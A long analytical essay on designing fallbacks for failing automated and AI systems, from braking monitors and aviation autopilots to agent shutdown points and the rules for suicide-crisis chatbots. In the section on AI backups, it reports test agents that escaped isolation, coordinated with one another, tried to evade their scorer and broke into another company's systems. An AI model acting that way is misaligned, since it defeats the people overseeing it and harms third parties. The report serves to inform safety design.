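"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the best-known way to hand over to a simpler controller. This design, the simplex architecture, lets a complicated, unverified controller run the machine as long as a simple, verified one could still take over and keep it safe. The complicated controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

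1. The designers list the states that the machine must never enter, such as touching an obstacle.
2. They calculate the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the backup can avoid all the forbidden ones.
3. Many times a second, a monitor works out the worst state the machine could reach before the next check if the main controller stays in charge.
4. If even that state lies inside the recovery region, the main controller carries on. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

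Suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup does nothing except brake, at *b* = 5 m/s². The monitor checks every *T* = 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate by at most *a* = 2 m/s². The main controller may keep driving only while the gap *d* satisfies

*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the third is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. With these numbers the sum is 2 + 0.01 + 40.8, so the backup has to brake once the gap falls below about 43 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard after regaining control needs about 94 metres if regaining control takes the average 2.7 seconds, and 440 metres if it takes 20 seconds.

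The monitor checks only speed and distance, not whether the main controller is right or how confident it is. It can therefore catch a failure that the main controller has not detected, which is a big advantage over a fallback that starts only when the system reports uncertainty.

But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. On ice the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s², and a sensor that misses the lorry will give the monitor the wrong gap. The design also needs a forbidden state that someone can define and measure, which is usually possible for machines that move but much harder for decisions about people. No equation gives the recovery region of a credit model, for example. A bank can cap total lending or set off an alarm if the refusal rate jumps, but a model could wrongly refuse many applicants without breaching either limit.

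### Fail closed and fail open

An electric door lock has to do something when the power goes off. If a magnet holds the door shut, the door unlocks. This is failing open, because access continues. If the lock has a spring-loaded bolt that needs power to withdraw, the door stays locked, which is failing closed. (Plumbers and electricians use the words differently: an open valve lets water through, while an open circuit stops the current.)

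Whether it is safer to fail open or fail closed depends on the system. A store of dangerous drugs should fail closed, and a fire exit should fail open. Many doors avoid the choice by locking from the outside but always opening from the inside. Designers of AI systems can often do the same. A payment filter that breaks down could let through small payments to familiar recipients and hold large ones to new accounts.

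The human-first rule allows a failed system only to hold still, so in effect it requires every system to fail closed. If a face-recognition system that controls the exits of an office building broke down during a fire, the rule would keep the doors locked until a guard released them. This example refutes the universal claim, although a supporter could reply that any sensible law would exempt fire exits. It is harder to say how many other exemptions the rule would need.

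### Where a person would come too late

*Early initiation of safety systems*, the guidance that the UK's nuclear regulator (ONR) gives its inspectors, aims for safety systems that keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the need for protection is first indicated, without relying on operator action. Operators may still act during that time, and the guidance discusses what they might do, but the designer can't count on them when arguing that the plant is safe.

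The guidance covers actions to "initiate, moderate or disable" a safety system, and moderating or disabling one matters as much as initiating it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators who had misread the situation cut back the flow within minutes, and part of the core melted.

Stopping a system isn't always enough to make it safe. In a nuclear reactor, control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 6% of full power, and needs cooling for days. "Passive" plants such as Westinghouse's AP1000 use gravity, evaporation and natural circulation for this, and are designed to stay safely shut down for 72 hours without an operator. When a member of the public objected that the AP1000 relied too heavily on passive systems, the US regulator disagreed, replying in NRC (2006) that it had required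 tests to show that they would perform as predicted. Somebody still has to be ready when the 72 hours run out.

In a fighter aircraft, the equivalent period lasts seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it does this at the last instant and needs nothing from the pilot, who can override it. The system resembles a simplex design in which the pilot is the complicated, unverified main controller.

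The system intervenes late on purpose. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, specifies that the system should activate only when it has to. If it interfered sooner, it would annoy pilots, who might then turn it off, as some truck drivers do with their emergency brakes.

Published counts of how many aircraft it has saved differ. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Safety Center adds three F-22s, in incidents from 2016, 2020 and 2021, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin accepts only the 2020 incident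 as a save by the software, according to EurAsian Times. An F-22 has one seat, so the total is 13 aircraft and 14 pilots by Lockheed Martin's count, and 15 aircraft and 16 pilots by the Air Force's. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which looks out of date. The F-16 figure was already 12 in April 2022, so either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or the figure hasn't been updated.

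In one of the F-22 incidents, the system took control at 4,520 feet above the sea, with the nose 42 degrees down and the aircraft flying at 800 miles an hour. At that speed and angle, it would have hit the water in just under six seconds. Such dives usually result from spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose track of which way is up, so a pilot given only a warning would have had to regain a sense of direction before correcting the aircraft. A count of saves doesn't include cases where the system acted wrongly or failed to act. Still, Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy was convinced enough to plan to install it on two more types of jet.

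Garmin Autoland, a system for small aircraft, performs a much longer task. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio and lands. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The operator said in a statement quoted by The Air Current that the system engaged automatically once the cabin air became too thin. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

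The pilots were conscious throughout. They chose to let the system continue as a precaution, although its automated messages indicated that they were incapacitated, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The landing proved that the equipment works outside a test, but not that it saved anyone, since the crew could probably have landed by themselves. In 2005, by contrast, the crew of a Helios Airways flight passed out after their aircraft failed to pressurise, and all 121 people on board died. A rule that made the aircraft wait for a pilot's decision would not help a crew in that condition. Autoland starts without a pilot but lets a capable one take over, so it suits both situations.

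### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

An automatic fallback can also do great harm. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

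| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph and misclassifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving. |
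| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The woman was severely injured. Koopman and Cruise both put the distance at about 20 feet, or six metres. The pull-over was the fallback, meant to bring the car to its minimal risk condition. The car had been standing still for a twentieth of a second when its safety program moved it. The investigators identified no faulty hardware or software. The car had wrongly detected a side impact, and the fallback did what its designers intended in that case.

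A second automatic fallback limited the harm. The trapped woman's legs made a wheel spin, and the car responded by slowing to a halt, although it did not recognise that anybody was there. Without that fallback, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

This crash is the best road example in support of the human-first rule. If the car had stayed still, the remote staff would have been connected within five seconds, and their video showed a pedestrian on the bonnet. Koopman concludes that a short wait for remote help after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic, and that no car should move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. The staff's other decisions that night were less reassuring. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander, and Cruise first classified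 the crash as minor based on the remote team's report.

A fixed rule to stay put after hitting anything unidentified could have achieved the same result. It would need no judgement until somebody wanted to move the car. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers preferred a fast pull-over because the city had strongly criticised its cars for blocking streets. The blackout put other companies under the same pressure to keep streets clear. A car should clear the lane after encountering a dark traffic light but stay where it is after a collision, so the fallback has to depend on what has just happened, which the car may also get wrong.

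### Forty-five minutes without an automatic stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, started using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete program, and a reused setting switched it on. That program kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. Knight's software was ordinary code, not AI, but the failure would look the same in an AI trading system.

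In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost roughly $460 million getting out of them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which fined the firm in 2013, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but no automatic control enforced it. At that morning's average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading after about one second.

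Knight had people available throughout. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Then, while searching for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

Cruise's automatic system moved the car when it should have kept it stopped, and Knight had no automatic way to stop its system. A simple stop that lasts until somebody understands the problem would have worked in both cases. This human-restart rule works well wherever stopping does little harm.

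### When stopping is also dangerous

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. Many now wear a pump whose software reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. If the sensor stops sending readings, the software can no longer calculate how much insulin to give.

When automated insulin pumps stop receiving glucose readings, most return to a preset background rate that the patient and a doctor have agreed on beforehand. Tandem's Control-IQ software, for example, does so after about 20 minutes without a reading. Stopping delivery would be unsafe because pumps use fast-acting insulin, and a person whose pump stays off can become dangerously ill within hours. Holding the last setting for long is also unsafe, because it may have been a high dose after a meal, and too much insulin can cause unconsciousness.

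The preset rate is rarely ideal, because it doesn't account for things like a fever or a long run that afternoon. But it is seldom badly wrong for the first few hours, which gives the patient time to replace the sensor. The pump also sounds an alarm so that the patient can step in, but the patient may be asleep.

Weeks earlier, in a clinic, a person decided what this fallback should do, with time to think and the patient's records to hand. For systems that cannot be stopped without harm, deciding in advance may be the most useful form of human control available. The setting has to be kept up to date, because a rate that suited a child last year may be wrong now.

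A wrong sensor reading is more dangerous than a missing one. If the sensor reports high glucose when the true level is low, the software gives insulin to somebody who needs sugar, and nothing triggers the fallback. Dose limits reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Whether a second AI can be the backup

Some tasks are too open-ended for a preset dose or a braking rule. If an AI system that answers patients' questions or manages a company's purchasing fails, another AI system may be the only automatic replacement that can do the whole job.

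Separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes them less reliable as fallbacks for each other. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to one specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable. But two or more failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent, probably because some cases are hard for everybody. Today's AI models have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on overlapping data with similar methods.

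AI agents pose a further problem because, unlike the students' programs, they can influence one another while they run. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet and tried to evade the program scoring them, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

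Those agents were working side by side, and none was a standby for another. But two agents that are independent when a company installs them can lose that independence once one can read what the other has written. A backup that begins by reading the failed agent's log may repeat its mistakes. The backup is safer if it starts from a clean state and works from the original facts, without access to the failed agent's messages.

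The backup still needs to know which payments have already gone out. Ordinary software can keep this record, provided neither agent can edit it.

Companies also need to test whether their agents are as separate as they think. In the July incident, Hugging Face's staff and agents stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Those agents helped as a safeguard, but they belonged to a different company and had no part in the test.

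For many jobs, an older, simpler program is the better backup. It does less, but people can find out in advance exactly what it will do.

### Agents that act through many services

No single shutdown point is enough to fully stop an agent that books travel, pays invoices and sends emails for a company. Perez lists six such points: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model stops producing output, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the company cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power can destroy logs that investigators need. Stopping the agent at any of the six points does not recall a sent email or reverse a completed payment.

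Perez would require whoever controls each place where the agent operates to maintain the ability to stop it there, and would require them all to agree on a plan before the agent is deployed. Stop commands must also be authenticated, since an agent that obeys any plausible request to stop is easy to hijack. He assumes some stops will still fail, and proposes three safeguards for when they do.

The first is a fallback that does not depend on AI. Where an agent controls physical equipment, the manufacturer would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or training. This is a human fallback, but using it is optional, and automatic safeguards can still act first. It can help only with dangers that someone on the spot can interrupt, and bystanders may not use it, just as nobody pressed the stop button on the escalator near Boston.

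Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going while an AI system is down. The minimum level would be set for each sector and would be enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. They would not have to restore normal service, which makes the duty affordable. The requirement would also make regulators more willing to order a system stopped, because stopping it would do less damage.

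His third safeguard limits the irreversible actions an agent can take. The law would require a delay between the instruction and the final effect of certain actions. For instance, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. Copies of essential records would also be kept where the agent can't reach them.

The delay has to be longer than it takes to notice the failure. Suppose an agent starts sending 500 wrong payments an hour, and the bank holds each one for an hour. If someone notices within the hour, the bank can cancel them all. If it takes three hours, 1,000 payments have gone through and the bank can cancel only the last 500. If a failure goes unnoticed for months, no delay that customers would tolerate is long enough. Perez would delay only actions harmful enough to justify it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.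 Lawmakers would have to decide which actions to include, which is difficult.

He also discusses processors that would work only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation. They would fail closed, so the agent would stop if the authorisation lapsed. That protects against an agent that resists being switched off, but a lapse could also shut down a hospital's systems. The proposal makes sense only alongside the minimum-service duty.

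### Whether higher stakes call for more human control

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro, who teaches business ethics at Santa Clara University, argues that people should put their effort into design, by deciding what data to use, what counts as a risk, and how to weigh fairness against efficiency. In a crisis there is little time, and people who intervene late are often slow and inconsistent, with the same biases and gaps in knowledge that the system was supposed to correct. Most people assume that graver possible harms call for closer human control of each decision, which Santoro calls understandable but in important respects mistaken.

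One of his examples is a system that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Officers could override individual dispatches, but the bias would still be in the model. He is right, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. Its averaging method stayed in place for years despite tribunal rulings in individual cases.

Santoro's other example, a system that looks for possible attackers by watching vehicles, is weaker. A white van isn't suspicious by itself, but officers on the ground may notice that it is being driven oddly or is in a strange place for that time. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can build them into the model. But experienced people often can't list the cues they respond to, and an attacker may do something that nobody has seen before. Careful design reviews also miss things, as they did with Flight 72.

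The essay offers no data, so its claim can only be judged against known cases. It fits a nuclear plant in the first half hour of an accident, or a jet diving towards the sea. It does not fit a missile warning, where the stakes are at least as high and the right response in 1983 was for a person to doubt the computer. The cases differ in the effect of waiting. A reactor without cooling gets worse by the minute, whereas a government that delays a launch on a doubtful alarm keeps most of its options. High stakes are a reason to demand more proof that a fallback works, but they don't determine whether a person or a machine should provide the fallback.

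Santoro still wants managers to be "ever vigilant" for unintended results. Regular reviews of accumulated outcomes would suit people better than constant watching and be more likely to reveal a bias like the one in his police example.

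## How vulnerable people change the answer

A fallback that works for nearly all users can still be dangerous for a few. When an insulin pump returns to its preset rate and sounds an alarm, an adult who wakes up can replace the sensor, but a toddler can't, and a person with dementia may not know what the alarm means.

People can be vulnerable to a failure in four ways. They may be less able than most to notice it, contest it, wait for a remedy, or absorb the harm. Laws tend to treat these as one condition, usually by naming groups such as children or the elderly. But the four kinds of vulnerability call for different, sometimes opposite, fallbacks.

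### Four ways to be vulnerable

Someone who can't notice a failure won't report it. A lonely teenager whose chatbot agrees with everything may think it is working well. The human-available rule does little for this teenager, because it relies on the user to ask for help. Somebody else has to look for the failure and step in without being asked. A program can do much of the looking, but there is good reason to involve a person before any drastic intervention, because a user who can't recognise a failure may not recognise a mistaken intervention either.

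Other people know that something is wrong but can't do much about it. They may not read the language of the refusal letter, or they may fear that a complaint will make the agency look harder at the rest of their file. These people benefit least from a right to request human review. An automatic review, like the one Texas in effect requires before a health insurer refuses treatment, serves them better.

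An automatic response can be better than a human one when the people affected cannot wait. In the US Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, 37% of adults said they would not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. If a failure cuts off such a person's income, a careful human decision that takes three weeks may come after the rent is due. An automatic step that restores the money the same day is better, even if it is cruder.

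If the people at risk are less able to absorb harm, there is reason to demand a more reliable safeguard, but not to prefer a human one to an automatic one or the reverse. A hard stop that startles a young bus passenger can break an older passenger's hip, whether a driver or a program applied the brakes.

One person can be vulnerable in several of these ways at once. A teenager who tells a chatbot about wanting to die may be unable to judge its answers or wait for better ones. The case is then strongest both for a human who steps in without being asked and for an instant automatic response.

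The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider vulnerable people but does not specify which fallback to use. Under Article 9, providers must run a risk management process that considers whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. A provider could meet this duty with a human fallback, an automatic one or a warning label, provided the rest of its risk management is adequate. Like Article 14, Article 9 does not apply yet. The Act also does not automatically count consumer companion chatbots as high-risk, though some members of the European Parliament want it to, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

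### China's draft and what replaced it

China came close to requiring a human in exactly the teenager's situation. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under Article 11, the provider had to intervene as necessary if a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If it detected a high risk to the user's life, health or property, it had to send prepared messages that comforted the user, encouraged them to seek help and offered professional assistance. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

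A crisis like this counts as a failure in the sense used here if the chatbot can't be trusted to handle it. The draft was still milder than the human-first rule, because it did not forbid the chatbot from sending a comforting message while a person was on the way. But unlike the laws described earlier, it required a person to join a live conversation without the user asking.

Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), the measures no longer require a human takeover. Under Article 13, a provider that discovers a user's extreme emotions must promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces or has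 suffered a major loss of property, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

A provider may still choose to put a human in the chat, but the text also appears to let it comply by using a program to send the messages and notify the family. The required safety assessments changed to match, with the draft's instruction to report on human takeovers replaced by a reference to "intervention management" in the final version.

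Other changes broadened the rules. The draft required guardian or emergency contact details at registration only from minors and older people, but the final measures require providers to collect such information from users generally. The privacy condition applied to assessing a user's emotions in the draft, and now covers both identifying the danger and responding to it. Contacting a relative reveals that something is wrong, so a provider has to reconcile the duty to make contact with the duty to protect privacy, and Article 13 doesn't specify how.

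Geopolitechs interprets the removal of the takeover requirement, along with the relaxing of other requirements, as a sign of a more pragmatic approach. Duan and colleagues describe the final duties but don't discuss why the takeover was removed, and neither source quotes an official reason. The regulator may have found the idea too expensive, too intrusive or too slow, or had some other reason, and the text doesn't show which.

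Duan and colleagues' law-firm summary describes the remaining duty as weaker than the text does. They write that providers must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary", whereas Article 13 requires prompt contact whenever the conditions apply. A company that follows the weaker reading risks a modest fine. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

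### Who counts as vulnerable

The Chinese measures single out users by age. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to provide any other companion service to children under 14. Older people get safety warnings and a prompt response to requests for help. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that this overlooks adults with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. They cite an American lawsuit over a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. Rules based only on age would have treated him as an ordinary adult.

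Dong and Wang would add mental condition to the criteria. For instance, before a user could start a highly immersive role-play, the provider would assess their risk through questionnaires, behaviour and any medical evidence they chose to supply. The provider would reassess the risk when the user's behaviour changed. Users could challenge the rating and have a person review it.

The diagnosis is right, but the remedy has problems. A company that sells companionship would be collecting psychiatric information about its customers, and people who most want to avoid being labeled mentally ill could lie. Dong and Wang also contradict themselves about consent. They say that a designated contact should advise and not control access, but their draft clause would give the contact that control, because a user with mental health problems would need the contact's consent to use emotional companionship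 services.

No checklist will identify every vulnerable person, because people can become vulnerable suddenly, for example after a bereavement or a diagnosis. This is a reason to consider what happens in the conversation as well as who the user is. Article 13 does this, since its crisis duties apply to users of any age.

### California and OpenAI

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies on referring users to outside help. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that companies offering companion chatbots must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must direct them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The user can then call and reach a person, but nobody has to enter the chat or contact a relative.

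Enforcement also differs. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, point out that California lets injured users sue for damages and gives companies some freedom in how they reduce the risk, while China prescribes the measures and supervises them centrally. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, connects this to different views of the user. She argues that American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases, whereas China's draft treats users of artificial intimacy as vulnerable from the start. This contrast helps explain the draft's mandatory takeover, but it is less useful for explaining the final version, which has weaker requirements.

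In posts from August and September 2025, OpenAI described a procedure for ChatGPT that combined automated responses with human review. ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. The company did not then refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, though human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police. For teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's, OpenAI added a human step. If its systems detected possible self-harm, a small, specially trained team reviewed the case, and the company alerted the parents if the team saw signs of acute distress.

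| | Who answers in the chat | Who else must or may be told |
|---|---|---|
| China's draft | A human, once the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm | Guardian or emergency contact |
| China's final measures | Not specified | Guardian or emergency contact |
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot, with a referral to a crisis service | Nobody |
| OpenAI, adults (August 2025) | The chatbot, with a referral | Nobody in self-harm cases |
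| OpenAI, linked teenagers (September 2025) | The chatbot, with a referral | Parents, after human review |

OpenAI's reviewers decide whether an alarm is serious enough to tell a parent about, but they don't talk to the teenager. In the Chinese draft, human judgement comes in at a different point.

### Why a person should answer

The first argument for a human takeover is that a person who reads the conversation afresh has not spent weeks agreeing with the user. The chatbot may have done so by the time the user mentions suicide, and the same model then has to recognise that the conversation has gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.

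Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, the system detected the risk and repeatedly told him to seek help, but nothing checked whether this was having any effect. A trained person would probably have tried something else much sooner.

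Unlike a message, a counsellor can also stay with somebody, ask whether they are alone and help them decide whom to call. For a user who thinks nobody cares, it may matter a great deal that a real person is asking.

### Why a person might make it worse

A human takes time to step in. In a 2009 study of 82 patients in Austria, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues found that nearly half reported ten minutes or less between first thinking of suicide in that episode and attempting it. A human who took over after 15 minutes would have been too late for them. An automatic response can start immediately and continue after the human joins.

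The number of conversations is also very large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people a week. If a human spent half an hour with each, the company would need 600,000 staff hours a week, or about 17,000 people working 35 hours each. By comparison, the 988 service handled about 16.5 million calls, texts and chats in its first three years, or roughly 106,000 a week on average. Singer and Sheehan describe the Chinese takeover as "logistically complicated", which if anything understates the difficulty.

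False alarms multiply the work, even when a detector is accurate. Suppose a service has a million weekly users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are in real danger. A detector that catches 95% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,425 of the people in danger, but it would also flag 9,985 others, such as novelists, students writing essays and people quoting a song. Seven out of eight alarms would be false. A false alarm that produces a hotline number is a nuisance, but one that brings a stranger into the chat or sends a text to the user's mother can do lasting damage.

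Unwanted contact can be harmful even when the alarm is correct. A teenager may be suicidal because of violence at home, and the guardian the company calls may be the person responsible. Article 13 has no explicit exception for this. A child can't choose a guardian the way an adult can name a friend as an emergency contact. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* raised a similar conflict over the draft, which let guardians demand deletion of a minor's chat history even if the minor firmly objected. The site suggests that those chats may be the only outlet some 16-year-olds have.

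Police involvement carries its own risks, and it can lead to involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied such hospitalisations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the fact that some doctors commit patients more readily than others. Among patients about whom doctors might disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months. The study covers one county, measures the effect of hospitalisation rather than of a welfare check, and doesn't apply to the clearest emergencies. Even so, the finding makes it hard to justify a low threshold for intervening by claiming that intervention can do no harm.

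The hardest objection is that some people confide in a chatbot because no human is there. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, has argued, as Singer and Sheehan report, that a crisis could get worse if a person suddenly appeared in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private. In the People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), a second-year middle-school student said that with AI there was no need to fear being blamed. The article also describes a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 pupils, nearly half of whom turned to AI when something troubled them. Dong Bihui's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) reports that in a survey by the same centre, over a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to a real person.

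An experiment supports the idea that this is more than a preference for convenience. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an on-screen interviewer about their mental health. Some believed that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a human was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed their sadness more openly. Users who learn that a person may appear whenever they mention suicide could learn not to mention it. The company would then lose the signal that triggers any kind of help. (Whether a human may read such a chat at all is also a question of confidentiality.)

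That reaction would be hard to measure, because people who stop confiding trigger no alarms. A company might see fewer crises in its data after introducing human takeovers and conclude that the policy was working.

### What the evidence can settle

No published study appears to have compared human takeover with automatic referral in crisis chats with an AI, so nobody knows which saves more lives. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither China's model of intervention nor California's model of liability had been tested at scale. Starting in July 2027, California will collect annual reports from companies. These will include the number of referrals and a description of protocols, but not whether users who received a hotline number called it or what happened to them afterwards.

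The nearest evidence comes from services where people choose to write to a human. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2021) surveyed users of the American crisis line's online chat. About two thirds of those with suicidal thoughts said the chat had helped, and just under half said they were less suicidal afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had asked for a person, which a ChatGPT user hasn't done. It makes it plausible that a counsellor can help through a text chat, but it is weak support for having one appear uninvited.

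On present evidence, the automatic response should come first and should include an easy way to reach a human counsellor in the same window. The chatbot should also drop any role-play, since comfort from a fictional lover is a poor substitute for help. A person should have to approve any step by the company that the user can't undo, such as telling a relative or calling the police, unless the danger is so immediate that even a short review would take too long. OpenAI's procedure for teenagers followed roughly this order. China's final measures, by contrast, could allow a program to notify a family based on an unchecked alarm, because the regulator removed the human takeover, the only step that would have required a person to look at the conversation.

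Review before contact also takes much less staff time than a takeover. In the example above, the detector produced 11,410 alarms a week. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about 570 hours, the work of 16 full-time staff. These reviewers would miss some real emergencies, and the company should publish how quickly they respond.

If a user ignores several referrals over several weeks, the response should become stronger, and a trained person should review the pattern. That person may then decide to write to the user, openly as a human, and the user could decline the contact. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with Xin, says that the Chinese rules will have to keep addressing in practice how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection. Letting users refuse gives up some protection,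 but fewer of them would probably stop talking.

Providers can also withdraw the service. Cui (2026) reports in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* that two large Chinese AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, both scheduled the withdrawal of their custom chatbot characters for 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Doubao attributed its decision to product changes, so the rules may not have been the cause, but users who depended on those characters still lost them on a fixed date. For someone already isolated, the end of the service can be a failure that needs its own fallback, but the measures require providers only to give notice.

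### When a welfare payment stops

A person in a crisis chat may need help within minutes. Somebody whose benefits have stopped usually has days, but the danger grows as their money runs out. Continuing to pay benefits automatically is a simple fallback that protects people while they wait for a human.

Omega Young, a woman in Indiana with ovarian cancer, missed an appointment to renew her state health coverage because she was in hospital. The state had recently automated much of its welfare system and replaced local caseworkers with call centres, and it cut off her benefits on the grounds that she had failed to cooperate. Young noticed the error and appealed, but she couldn't wait for the decision. She died on 1 March 2009 and won the appeal the next day, as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks recounts in *Automating Inequality* (2018).

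American law had partly addressed this problem decades earlier. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because an eligible person might otherwise lose the means to live while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court did not require a hearing before disability benefits ended, partly because eligibility for them did not depend on financial need. Both decisions therefore depended partly on how well people could cope with a wait, although many disabled people with no savings would dispute the court's assumption that they could cope better than welfare recipients.

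The human-first rule isn't enough by itself, because it can also hold up a payment due on Friday. If an agency suspects an error and freezes everything, the claimant isn't paid. The law has to specify that a freeze means continuing to pay the last amount that a person or a working system approved.

Whether this is the less harmful choice depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *p* be the share of its stop decisions that are mistaken, and *r* the share of overpayments that the agency can recover later. Let *h* be how many times worse it is to withhold a pound from someone entitled to it than to lose a pound to someone who isn't. Keeping the payments going does less harm if

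*h* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) ÷ *p*.

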